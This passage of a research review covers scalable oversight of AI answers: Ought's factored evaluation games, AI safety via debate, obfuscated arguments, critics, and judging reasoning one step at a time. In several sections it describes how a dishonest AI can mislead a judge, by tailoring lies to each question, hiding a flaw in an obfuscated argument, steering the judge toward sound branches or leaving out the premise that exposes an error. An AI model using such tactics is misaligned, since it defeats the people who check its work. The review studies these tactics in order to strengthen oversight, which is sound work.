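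Paul Christiano and William Saunders suggested that the judge always ask the experts for a procedure for choosing between the two answers, and then follow it. This turns the difficult choice of questions into another question for the experts. In the museum case, an honest expert might recommend looking up the ticket price for each member of the family, while a malicious one might recommend checking the arithmetic, which is correct. The judge has to recognise that checking the arithmetic would miss the error.

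In the fourth strategy, which Saunders called "Factored Justification" and Mati Roy called "Factored Explanation", the experts write a complete hierarchical argument for each answer in a standard format before the judge asks anything. The judge then checks these two reasoning trees instead of asking open-ended questions.

Two trees could make it much easier for the judge to decide what to open. In the museum case, both trees list the pass at $250, but one lists a visit at $100 and the other at $80. The judge opens that item in both trees and finds the same ticket prices but different answers to whether both children pay. The judge then opens the evidence for those answers and learns that children under 4 enter free. Following the disagreement leads the judge to this fact without having to think of the children's ages beforehand.

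Writing the whole argument first also commits the experts to it. A malicious expert can shape each lie to fit the latest question when a judge asks questions one at a time, but a lie in a finished tree has to hold up whichever items the judge opens. However, the experts decide what the tree contains, so the judge again has no item to open on anything they both left out. A malicious expert could also organise an argument so differently from the honest one that their items don't line up, which may be why the strategy calls for a standard format.

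Ought thought that none of the four strategies was sufficient by itself, though each contained ideas worth developing. It planned to have its employees design strategies, and to test them on single-layer trees before larger ones. In its next published experiment, in January 2020, experts built the argument in advance and each judge saw only one step. Ought hoped that people with no knowledge of a field could eventually spot-check complex arguments by experts in that field.

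The available record of the project stops soon afterwards. Evans (2020) announced the January results in the post *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The AI safety researcher Wei Dai later commented on the post that the results did not seem very conclusive. Dai could find no further updates and asked what had happened.

### What the 2019 game leaves open

The 2019 game had no comparison groups. To test whether judges benefit from choosing their questions, Ought would have needed to give the same pairs of answers to judges who saw the whole review, judges who saw only a short summary, and judges who could ask nothing. Without these groups, a high success rate would have been hard to interpret, because some wrong answers might have looked implausible from the start. Ought also could not have attributed the failures to the questions judges chose, because a judge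 who read the whole review might have made some of the same mistakes.

The budget also applied to each judge, not to the whole tree. If one judge for each of the 42 subquestions and one for the original question had each read the full 650 characters, they would have read about 28,000 characters in total. The film reviews in Ought's January 2020 experiment were about 5,000 characters long. The game therefore tested whether many people who each see very little can replace one person who sees everything. It didn't test whether one person can save effort by reading selectively, and a fair test of that would have to count everything that anyone reads.

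One of the judges' two experts was also always trying to be honest, and every disagreement between the experts was a sign that something might be wrong. Users of AI systems normally get a single answer, without a second one from an honest expert to compare it with.

Finally, the gap between judge and expert was artificial, because Ought's judges could have understood the review if the rules had let them read it. Stuhlmüller wanted to widen the gap by using experts who had read an entire book, who could search the internet, or who knew physics when the judge did not. With physics, a judge could read the decisive passage and still not know what it means, so the last step may no longer be a choice between two plain quotations.

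## Whether the judge, an opponent or chance picks the branch

Ought's judges chose their own questions and had trouble choosing well. The questions could instead be chosen at random, by the AI system that wrote the answer, or by a second AI that gains by exposing an error.

A judge knows their own doubts and may know facts the system overlooked, such as the age of the younger child. But the judge can't see what lies under a closed item, and a blandly worded item won't draw their attention. A random pick doesn't depend on what the tree contains, so it rarely reaches a lone error. Its advantage is that nobody can steer it, and a system that can't predict which item will be opened can't put an error where it is sure to be missed.

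The system that wrote the answer has the most information about the tree and may be able to identify its shaky steps. In *ACT as Human* (2025), people had a fixed budget for checking labels that AI models had given to images and texts. On a set of about 50,000 images, random selection wasted 4,866 checks on labels that were already correct. When GPT-4o picked out its own doubtful labels, this number fell to 2,805. On about 8,000 images of cars, the reduction was much smaller, from 704 to 594.

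But a system can only flag mistakes it suspects. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgments from 416 people on tasks such as fact-checking and spotting unsafe actions by AI agents. In one version, Google's model Gemini split each task into subtasks and answered each one several times. Where its answers agreed, people saw them as suggestions they could edit, and they answered the rest themselves. Groups of three people voting together were right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. On the questions that Gemini alone got wrong, however, they were right 21.8% of the time with the help and 36.2% without it. On one set of questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. The comparison is observational, but it suggests that people miss a system's confident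 errors when the system decides what they look at. A system trained to get its answers accepted could make this worse by steering the judge toward its soundest branch.

### Debate: an opponent picks the path

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes letting an opponent pick the branch. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge decides which one gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, but neither side has to defend a falsehood, since both may give the same answer. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game.

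The judge follows a single path through the tree. If the root claim is false but would follow from its subclaims, at least one subclaim must be false. The opponent names a false one, and the first system has to defend it with further subclaims, at least one of which must also be false. This continues until they reach something the judge can check. If the root claim is true, the first system can answer truthfully all the way down, and the opponent has no false subclaim to point to. The judge can leave the other branches closed because an opponent who knew of a better target would have chosen it.

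Irving and colleagues illustrate this with counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. Bob asks her to split the count, and she says four lie below 8 and three from 8 to 15. The first figure is correct, so Bob disputes the second. Alice now says there is one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks the upper range again, and Alice says there is one in 12 and 13 and one in 14 and 15. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge has added a few small numbers and checked whether one number is prime. With a million numbers, Bob would need about 20 choices, and the judge would still check only one number.

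In the museum tree, the opponent says that a visit costs $80, not $100, so the judge opens Q1. The opponent then disputes Q1c, "Do both children pay?", and the judge opens it and reads that children under 4 enter free. A judge picking at random would have a 1 in 15 chance of making those two openings in that order. If the system had given the correct tree, ending in $70, the opponent could still have disputed Q1c, but the price list would have supported the system.

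Irving and colleagues also tested a simple version of debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. Given six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debate, an honest player and a liar each claimed a digit and took turns revealing one real pixel at a time, three each. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar chose half the pixels and could pick the most convincing of nine false digits. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% for random pixels and 85.2% for debate.

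The liar had to name a false digit in advance. When the liar could instead change its answer during the game, the honest player won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels. This lower win rate supports writing the whole tree before anyone questions it. The judge was a program, which can't get tired or favor a pleasing answer, so the result shows only that a judge with a tiny budget can do much better when opponents choose what it inspects than when chance does.

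### What debate could settle in theory

Computer scientists sort questions by the resources needed to answer them. They usually call a computation feasible if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs within this limit and ask which questions it could settle with different kinds of help.

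With one AI proposing solutions, the program can settle the questions in the class NP, whose solutions are feasible to check, as with a filled-in Sudoku. With two AIs debating for a feasible number of turns, it can settle every question in PSPACE, which contains all the questions a computer could answer with a feasible amount of memory, however long it ran. These include counting the primes among all numbers of a given length and finding perfect play in a game with a limited number of moves. Complexity theorists generally believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

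Irving and colleagues offer this as an analogy. The result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power who play perfectly, and a judge who never errs on the final step.

Under similar assumptions, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. One debater writes down every step of a computation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 20 binary digits to learn which step is in dispute, then three more for its result and two inputs. A judge who opened steps at random would need to open half a million to have an even chance of finding the error if there were only one.

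### Ought's Most Interesting Branch

Ought adopted a single path because its question trees had grown too large to finish, and an unfinished tree can't show whether a way of questioning leads judges to the honest answer. Under Most Interesting Branch, the honest and malicious experts agreed on one path and conceded the rest of the tree to each other. A tree three levels deep then needs three questions, instead of as many as 258 if each judge asked six.

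The rule depends on agreement, and a malicious expert has no reason to agree to the branch that contains the lie. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can pick the branch without anyone's agreement.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people, in which the choice of branch caused more trouble. If both debaters could propose where to go next and one proposal was picked at random, the dishonest debater could keep steering back to the same question, and the debate might never end. Barnes and Christiano therefore made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose the branch. If only one debater was willing to do so, that debater chose. If both were, one of them was picked at random, and if neither was, the debate ended.

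### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano could not solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, which both debaters know to be wrong although neither can say where the error is. The opponent in the museum example has to know that Q1c is the faulty item, but in a large enough argument, the opponent may know only that a fault exists.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims it has none and splits the claim into two parts, that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. One part must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. Each further split poses the same problem. In a tree with ten such splits and one false item among the 1,024 at the bottom, an honest debater who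 has to guess each time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it, the same as if the branches were picked at random.

A judge might notice that factoring is much harder than following the proof behind the quick test, and Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice. They were more worried about their physics questions, where a dishonest debater could argue for a subclaim that followed from the false answer but had about a 50% chance of being true anyway, and then repeat the process. After many rounds, the debater was either defending something true or had collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion. Nothing at the early splits showed which half contained the mistake.

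Rejecting every long argument with many necessary steps would not help, because honest arguments can look the same. Barnes and Christiano had filled in less than half of two honest physics trees, and each tree already had about 30 items. To favour the honest side at the bottom, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single item. The honest debater may have reached the answer by intuition or experience, which a layperson can't check step by step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that judges can trust an argument only if random descent would find a flaw, either because the argument is small or because overturning it would take many errors.

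### Two replies: probabilities and weighted chance

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the prover, the system defending the answer, picks the branch. It splits its claim into subclaims. Its opponent, the estimator, only states how likely each subclaim is to be true and doesn't have to find the flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the process repeats on that subclaim. Human judgment settles the last subclaim. The prover earns points for being right about the direction of an error, in proportion to the error's size.

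Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only ten percentage points and the prover earns little. If the prover hides the flaw the same way one level down, the error shrinks to about one point. An honest prover gains when the estimator doubts everything, because the true subclaims hold up when the judge reaches them.

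The guarantee needs a stable argument and a prover that can correctly answer every subclaim it raises. An argument is stable if, when each subclaim has at most a small chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, for some modest number ρ. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies do so has ρ = 4. An argument of 50 steps that fails if any one of them is wrong has ρ = 50. The protocol rejects a correct answer that has no stable argument, which leads to more false alarms rather than more accepted errors. The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions. The computation the estimator needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims per split. A July 2026 revision by Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the main theorem of an earlier draft, which had defined stability wrongly.

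*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) returns to random selection for the same kind of problem. The opponent either wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, or draws a subclaim at random with probabilities computed from the argument's structure. Suppose a system claims that two-thirds of the papers in a field support some assumption, to argue that a majority do. If a majority don't, at least a sixth of all the papers must be falsely listed as supporting it. Even without knowing which listings are false, an opponent who draws one at random has at least a one in four chance, (1/6) / (2/3), of finding a false one.

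If each paper's verdict rested on another such vote, and so on for three levels, one run would reach a false item at the bottom with probability at least 1/64, so about 190 runs would catch a lie 95% of the time. If each vote covered 99 papers, the full tree would have 99³, or roughly 970,000, items at the bottom. If the system claimed only 50 supporters out of 99, one false entry would overturn the result, so the opponent would have to check all 50, and the system would lose for making so fragile an argument. Li and colleagues prove that no method that treats human judgment as a black box, using only its verdicts, can do substantially better. Like the earlier results, these theorems assume idealised debaters and a judge whose verdicts define the truth.

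### Judges who cannot read the source

Experiments with people have mostly tested a looser kind of debate, in which the judge reads the whole exchange. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words, which the judges never saw. Two copies of a language model that had read the story argued for different answers over three rounds, and software marked which of their quotations were genuine. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single model argued for an answer that was right half the time, and the judge questioned the model. Transcripts in both conditions were at most 900 words long.

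| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. The debaters were models such as GPT-4-Turbo, which have long since been overtaken, but the design is still relevant to who should choose the branch. In one version of debate, judges could ask questions between rounds to direct the debaters to whatever they were unsure about. These judges were as accurate as those who only read. In consultancy, where the judge had to probe alone, wrong verdicts most often came from the judge failing to draw out the key quotations. In debate, they usually came from the honest side arguing weakly, often because it chose poor quotations. So an opponent chose what to reveal better than the judges did, though still far from perfectly.

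The advantage is less certain when the judge lacks expertise and the debaters have no hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judging claims about COVID-19 went from 63.2% correct to 70.1% after a debate, while those who heard a single adviser went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, analysed 507 human judgments about unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. They balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is still not much better than guessing between two options. A single adviser left accuracy roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude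 Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

### Critics that tell the judge where to look

A full debate may not be necessary. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker AI judges assess stronger models' answers to programming and logic problems, with nothing hidden from the judges. They compared a judge who heard only the answering model's defence with one who also heard a critic, which was free to agree or disagree. In three of five pairings of models, the critic cut the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while judges rejected right answers about as often as before. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges tended to repeat its objections without checking them. Removing the later rounds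 of argument made no measurable difference, so most of the benefit came from a single critique. These results fit the earlier arithmetic, in which a pointer helps only if it is better than the judge's own guess and the judge opens the item it points to, but five pairings are too few to establish that rule.

The best-known example with human reviewers is CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that attaches comments to quoted passages of code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) gave its comments to paid reviewers, who could keep, edit or delete them. Reviewers with CriticGPT wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone, and reported fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT did by itself. They often deleted comments but less often added their own, which suggests that CriticGPT's comments largely determined which problems they considered. McAleese and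 colleagues warn that invented bugs could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise avoid.

What a critic shows besides the location also matters. In fact-checking experiments, *Human-AI Complementarity* found that people relied too much on an assistant that displayed its explanation, confidence and verdict, and that showing only the search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust. In the museum case, a critic could show the judge the line about children under 4 and let the judge draw the conclusion.

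Critics also miss many mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) reports that researchers confirmed 263 (83.2%) of the 316 possible mistakes an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers. When they planted 90 mistakes, the checker found 60% of them. A judge who opened only what this checker flagged would waste few openings but would never reach the other 40%.

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested leading models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93, so several critics that miss different errors may guide a judge better than one. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which probably also add up when a judge follows several critics. All seven errors that every system missed were made by deleting information from a paper, so a critic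 may not help much with questions that a tree leaves out.

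## Judging one opened step without seeing the rest

A critic or an opponent can lead the judge to the right step, but the judge must still tell whether that step is sound. In the museum tree, someone who saw only Q1c and the price list line beneath it could not tell whether the answer was right, because neither gives the children's ages.

In factored evaluation, every judge assesses one step without seeing the rest. The same happens in a long tree when a judge opens a deep step without reading what leads up to it. Ought ran an experiment on how well people judge single steps and published it in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*.

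### Ought's claim trees

An expert read a whole film review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or that it was false. The same expert then argued for the claim, even when it was false, using subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations meant to undermine the argument's steps.

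Each tree came in three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it, which made a single step. At depth 2, subclaims supported the root claim and quotations supported the subclaims, which made 4.2 steps on average.

A judge saw one step and did not see the review. At the bottom of a depth-2 tree, the judge estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true, given the quotations. At the top, the judge assumed that all the subclaims were true and estimated how likely the root claim was to be true. Both estimates were percentages from 0 to 100.

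The analysis covers 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. They contain 207 depth-2 steps, and Ought collected 2,722 judgments across the three depths. Several people judged every step of every tree, so no one had to choose which steps to open. The experiment therefore measures the value of opening a step, the probability s in the earlier arithmetic, but not how well judges choose.

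### The weakest-link rule

To reach one verdict on each tree, Ought first combined the judges' percentages for each step by taking a chosen percentile. If four judges say 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%. A lower percentile gives more weight to the most sceptical judges. A step passed if this number was above a chosen threshold, and a tree passed only if all its steps did.

This is a weakest-link rule, since it rejects the whole argument if one step fails. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2024), a benchmark for programs that check reasoning, uses the same rule. The rule suits an argument that needs all of its steps. But a root claim with two independent supports can still hold if one fails, and the rule would reject it anyway.

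The rule also makes false alarms more likely as trees grow. Suppose a tree has four sound steps and judges wrongly reject each of them 10% of the time, independently. All four pass with probability 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so about 34% of sound trees fail. With 20 steps, 88% would fail. To keep the failure rate for sound trees at 10%, judges could wrongly reject only 2.6% of sound steps in the four-step tree and 0.5% in the 20-step tree.

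If one of the four steps is faulty and judges reject it 70% of the time, the tree passes with probability 0.3 × 0.9³, or about 22%, so judges reject 78% of these trees. But in 8% of these trees, they accept the faulty step and reject the tree only because they misjudge a sound one. Those cases count as error detection, although the judges would identify the wrong step.

### Results

Participants could not guess the answers from the root claims alone. At depth 0, their median judgment was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose between true and false, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. The table shows the results at each depth under different settings. Precision is the share of accepted root claims that were true, and recall is the share of true root claims that the method accepted.

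| Depth | Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72nd | 59% | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69% | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

Ought chose the settings in the first three rows separately for each depth, after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping precision above 80%. It measured performance on the same trees, so these figures are too favourable. Even at depth 0, where judges had no evidence, fitting produced an accuracy of 0.55.

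The best depth-2 setting caught 24 of the 25 false claims but also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones. Its precision of 0.91 comes from only eleven accepted trees. The 1st percentile of a step's judgments is close to the lowest one, so a single very sceptical judge could get a tree rejected. Each depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments. If judges rated a sound step below 23% only 3% of the time, about 38% of sound trees would be accepted, close to the 42% that Ought observed.

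With the 25th percentile of judgments and a threshold of 50%, the method rejected half of the true claims and only about two-thirds of the false ones. Using the median did no better, because participants tended to believe what they read. The average judgment of most steps was above 50%, even for claims the experts knew to be false. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought called the method brittle.

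Judges' ratings of single steps gave some evidence about whether the root claim was true. Nine trees with false root claims contained a step that judges found very weak, with a 25th percentile below 25%, as did one tree with a true root claim. But it is unclear from the data whether depth 2 was better than depth 1. Judges of the top step in a depth-2 tree could also read up to 600 characters, while depth-1 judges could read 400. Ought's employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote the claims and arguments, and chose claims that suited small trees.

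Splitting the work did not reduce the total reading either. The steps of an average depth-2 tree contained up to about 1,900 characters altogether, and seven or eight people judged each step. Together they read as many as 14,000 characters to judge a claim about a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

### Missing evidence

Ought examined the trees that failed at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine accepted false claims, though its published rates imply eight. In eight of the nine, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. Eight of the nine also had steps that were still too complex, and most trees had both problems.

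One root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite China's ban on the film. In simplified form, the subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that the film was spreading despite the ban. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The subclaims sound like support for the root claim, but none of them gives politics as the reason for the excitement.

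The second expert could not point out that the argument lacked a link, because rebuttals had to be quotations and the review contains no sentence making that point. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words, with supporting quotations underneath.

People also miss gaps when they can see all the reasoning. In an experiment reported in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI-written moral judgment of a pictured situation, with an explanation of the reasoning behind it. The researchers had removed a step from some explanations and put a contradiction or an invented detail into others. Readers reported an error in 39.4% of explanations with a missing step, 69.0% of those with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 15.5% of those with no error. Some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious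 to mention, which would make accepting the explanation less of a mistake.

Language models have the same weakness. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave them a document and a shortened copy and asked what was missing. They did poorly, though a simple program can solve this task. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, studied AI systems that draft doctors' notes from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, identical except for a single error in one note of each pair, and gave model judges the transcript. Judges scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the error was something added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact (chance is 50%).

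Different wording, repeated votes and automatic tuning of the prompt did not make the judges usefully better at finding omissions. Having the model first list the facts established in the consultation and then check the note for each one did help, though most omissions still went undetected. One version flagged 24.6% of notes with a missing fact and 2.7% of clean notes, and another flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Park and colleagues did find a large benefit from wording. Models found 31% of missing steps with a general prompt and 79% with one that described the types of error, at the same false-alarm rate. A prompt aimed specifically at omissions raised detection to 90%, but the false-alarm rate rose from 20% to 50%.

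A judge with a reasoning tree could use the same procedure by writing down, before opening anything, what the answer should depend on. For the museum pass, that means the price for each family member, the price of the pass and the number of visits. The judge could then see that nothing in the tree supports the assumption of four visits. However, Fox and colleagues gave their models a transcript to draw the list from, while a judge with only a question must know enough about the subject to make the list.

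### Quotations without their context

Some of Ought's judges saw evidence that supported the claim only when read without the rest of the review. One root claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and the quotations were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". Other passages make clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, for example by mentioning that one of them is a college graduate.

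Ought describes such cases as ones where the claim is more than 60% likely to be true given only the quotation, but less than 10% likely given the whole review. The text that the judge can't see therefore shifts the odds against the claim by a factor of more than 13. The second expert often could not fit enough of that text into a 200-character rebuttal because it was spread over the review.

Judges that see only one step rarely detect that context is missing. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) counts missing context as a problem only if adding it would change the verdict from true to false or the reverse, and notes that this may become clear only after the claim is checked.

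Short quotations also made the method reject true claims. A reviewer can show admiration for a film by describing scenes at length, without stating the opinion in any single sentence. Such indirect or ambiguous evidence contributed to six of the twelve rejections of true claims. In eight of the twelve, the experts who built the tree had made mistakes, such as writing an overly specific subclaim.

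Judges may need only a small part of a source, if it is the right part. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) gave three model judges AI-written text with or without the source it was supposed to follow. The best judge without the source was 58.7% accurate, averaged over sound and faulty text, and the worst judge with it was 77.5% accurate. In one case, an AI system answered that the cost of adding a second floor to a house could not be determined from the passages it had found. The judge found no error in this answer until it also received the passages, one of which gave a price per square foot.

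Judges who saw only the most relevant 11% of the source still found 98% of the errors that judges found with all of it. Ought's judges usually saw 200 characters of supporting quotation, about 4% of a 5,000-character review. The amount of text may matter less than who selects it, since an expert arguing for the claim chose Ought's supporting quotations. More text isn't always better. When Kumar and colleagues gave judges a plausible but wrong document of the same length, false complaints rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer.

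### After Ought

The January 2020 report set out plans for deeper trees, better instructions and claims chosen independently of the arguments. But Ought says it had finished its experiments on factored evaluation at the end of 2019. It then built Elicit, at first a tool for forecasters and later a research assistant. Ought's *Updates* page lists no further report on judging claim trees. Wei Dai's question about the missing follow-up got no reply under Evans's post. When someone asked on another forum whether anyone was still researching factored cognition, Stuhlmüller named researchers at New York University and OpenAI.

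### Putting the premises into the step

Later tests have mostly used language models as judges. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a small OpenAI model checked 1,860 steps from 200 AI-written solutions to competition mathematics problems. The model found fewer errors and raised more false alarms when it saw only the problem statement and the step than when it saw the whole solution. One reason is that the test counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier error, which a judge can't see from the step alone.

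Judging one step at a time with the whole solution in view was also inefficient. It took about 56 model calls per solution to find as many errors as reading the solution once in full.

Judging one step at a time worked when a model first rewrote the solution as short modules, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument between them. The judge then checked each module separately. In one solution, an earlier result showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative, but a later proof used it as if all the non-zero numbers in the set had the same sign. The judge noticed the difference when the earlier result was stated next to the later proof. Over eight runs, the full method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per solution than a judge reading the whole solution. On 16 research-level proofs that mathematicians had refereed, a stronger model found 66% of the errors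 with modules and 54% without, and about three-quarters of its complaints were correct either way.

In the museum tree, the same repair would change Q1c to "Do both children, aged 5 and 2, pay?" Anyone could then judge the step from the price list. But the AI system usually writes the questions, and it may leave out the premise that would expose its mistake. Barkallah and colleagues had a model compare each rewritten module with the original solution, but this check works only if somebody reads the original.

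Showing a judge only a step's premises can also make it too strict. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) compared models that saw all the earlier steps of a school mathematics solution with models that saw only the steps on which the current one depended. In flawed solutions, Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models tested, recognised 61% of mistaken steps when it saw all the earlier steps and 75% when it saw only the premises. But in fully correct solutions, its accuracy on each step fell from 98.6% to 94.7%. If errors were independent, the weakest-link rule would reject 42% of correct ten-step solutions when the model saw only the premises, up from 13% when it saw all the earlier steps.

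### From single verdicts to a verdict on the whole

Barkallah and colleagues had the same problem. When they treated every complaint about a module as correct, the method did worse than a single reading of the whole solution. They needed another model to review the complaints, discard those that were mistaken or were caused by the rewriting, and recheck each original step. In their work, checks of isolated steps were useful as leads for a judge that could see more of the solution.

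Isolated checks are more reliable when the steps are simple. *FineVerify* (2026) splits a search question into separate requirements and has a model check whether a proposed answer meets each one. Human reviewers agreed with 114 of 118 verdicts by one model and 142 of 148 by another. At the first model's rate of 96.6%, four independent checks would all be right about 87% of the time. Ought's judges had to weigh subtle points in a claim about a reviewer's feelings, and breaking up the argument had not made those points simple.

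Better instructions might reduce the disagreement among human judges. For *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic* (2024), people rated 1,000 single steps on a five-point scale under a detailed protocol. They gave the same rating 79% of the time, compared with 70% and 61% in two earlier collections that had much vaguer instructions but also different steps. Some steps will remain matters of judgment even with good instructions. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) gives the example of deciding how relevant an experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming, or secretly working against its developers' wishes. Experts may disagree about this, and a wrong decision could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

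A judge who cannot assess a step may do less harm by marking it "unverified" than by guessing. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from breaking news events into 1,169 subclaims. Splitting helped a model judge the rumours only when each subclaim came with its own matching evidence, and repeating all the evidence under every subclaim often made the results worse. Wrong verdicts on subclaims also carried over to the verdict on the rumour, and they did more damage than verdicts of "unverified". Ought's method had no "unverified" category, and every step either passed or failed. A judge who settled an argument's unverified steps before accepting or rejecting it would avoid some of these errors, but would have to open more of the tree.

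## Interfaces that take readers through reasoning step by step

Each of Ought's judges saw one step of an argument, but most people who check an AI system's answer can read all of its reasoning. Designers have tried to make that reasoning easier to read with interfaces that let readers change the inputs, play a solution back one step at a time, or see it as a diagram. The main experiments on these interfaces set no inspection budget, so they show whether a different layout helps people check reasoning but provide little evidence about how people choose what to read.

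### Changing the inputs

Before language models wrote out their reasoning, an interactive explanation usually let people change an input and see how the output changed. In *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019) tested this on 199 people with an algorithm for admitting students to a master's programme. The algorithm used 15 attributes, such as test scores, to give each applicant one of four ratings, from strong reject to strong accept.

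Some participants could change an applicant's attributes and see the new verdict, while others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. One version of each interface added a bar chart of how much each attribute contributed. A control group saw only a list of the attributes. Everyone answered 12 questions about the algorithm, such as whether raising an applicant's verbal test score from 150 to 165 would help more than raising the maths score by the same amount.

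| Interface | Correct answers out of 12 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| List of attributes (control) | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| Browsing | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| Browsing, with bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Changing inputs | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| Changing inputs, with bar chart | 7.5 | 11.9 |

People who could change the inputs answered 1.5 to 1.8 more questions correctly than people who could only browse. Cheng and colleagues report a gain of about two, but their regression appears to count the control group among the browsers. People who could change the inputs also spent over four minutes longer. Every other group answered 0.4 to 0.5 more questions correctly than the control group for each extra minute it spent. The interactive versions may therefore have worked mainly by getting people to spend longer on the algorithm. We can't tell from this experiment, because participants chose how long to spend, but the advantage might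 shrink or disappear under a fixed time limit.

The quiz tested whether people understood the algorithm, but someone can understand an algorithm without noticing when it is wrong. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, studied people's decisions, with 1,296 participants on each of three tasks. The tasks were to predict whether a defendant would break the terms of release before trial, to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years, and to guess a person's profession from a short biography. Some groups saw an AI's prediction with the most influential details highlighted. Another group could also change the defendant's details, or delete words from the biography, to see whether the prediction changed.

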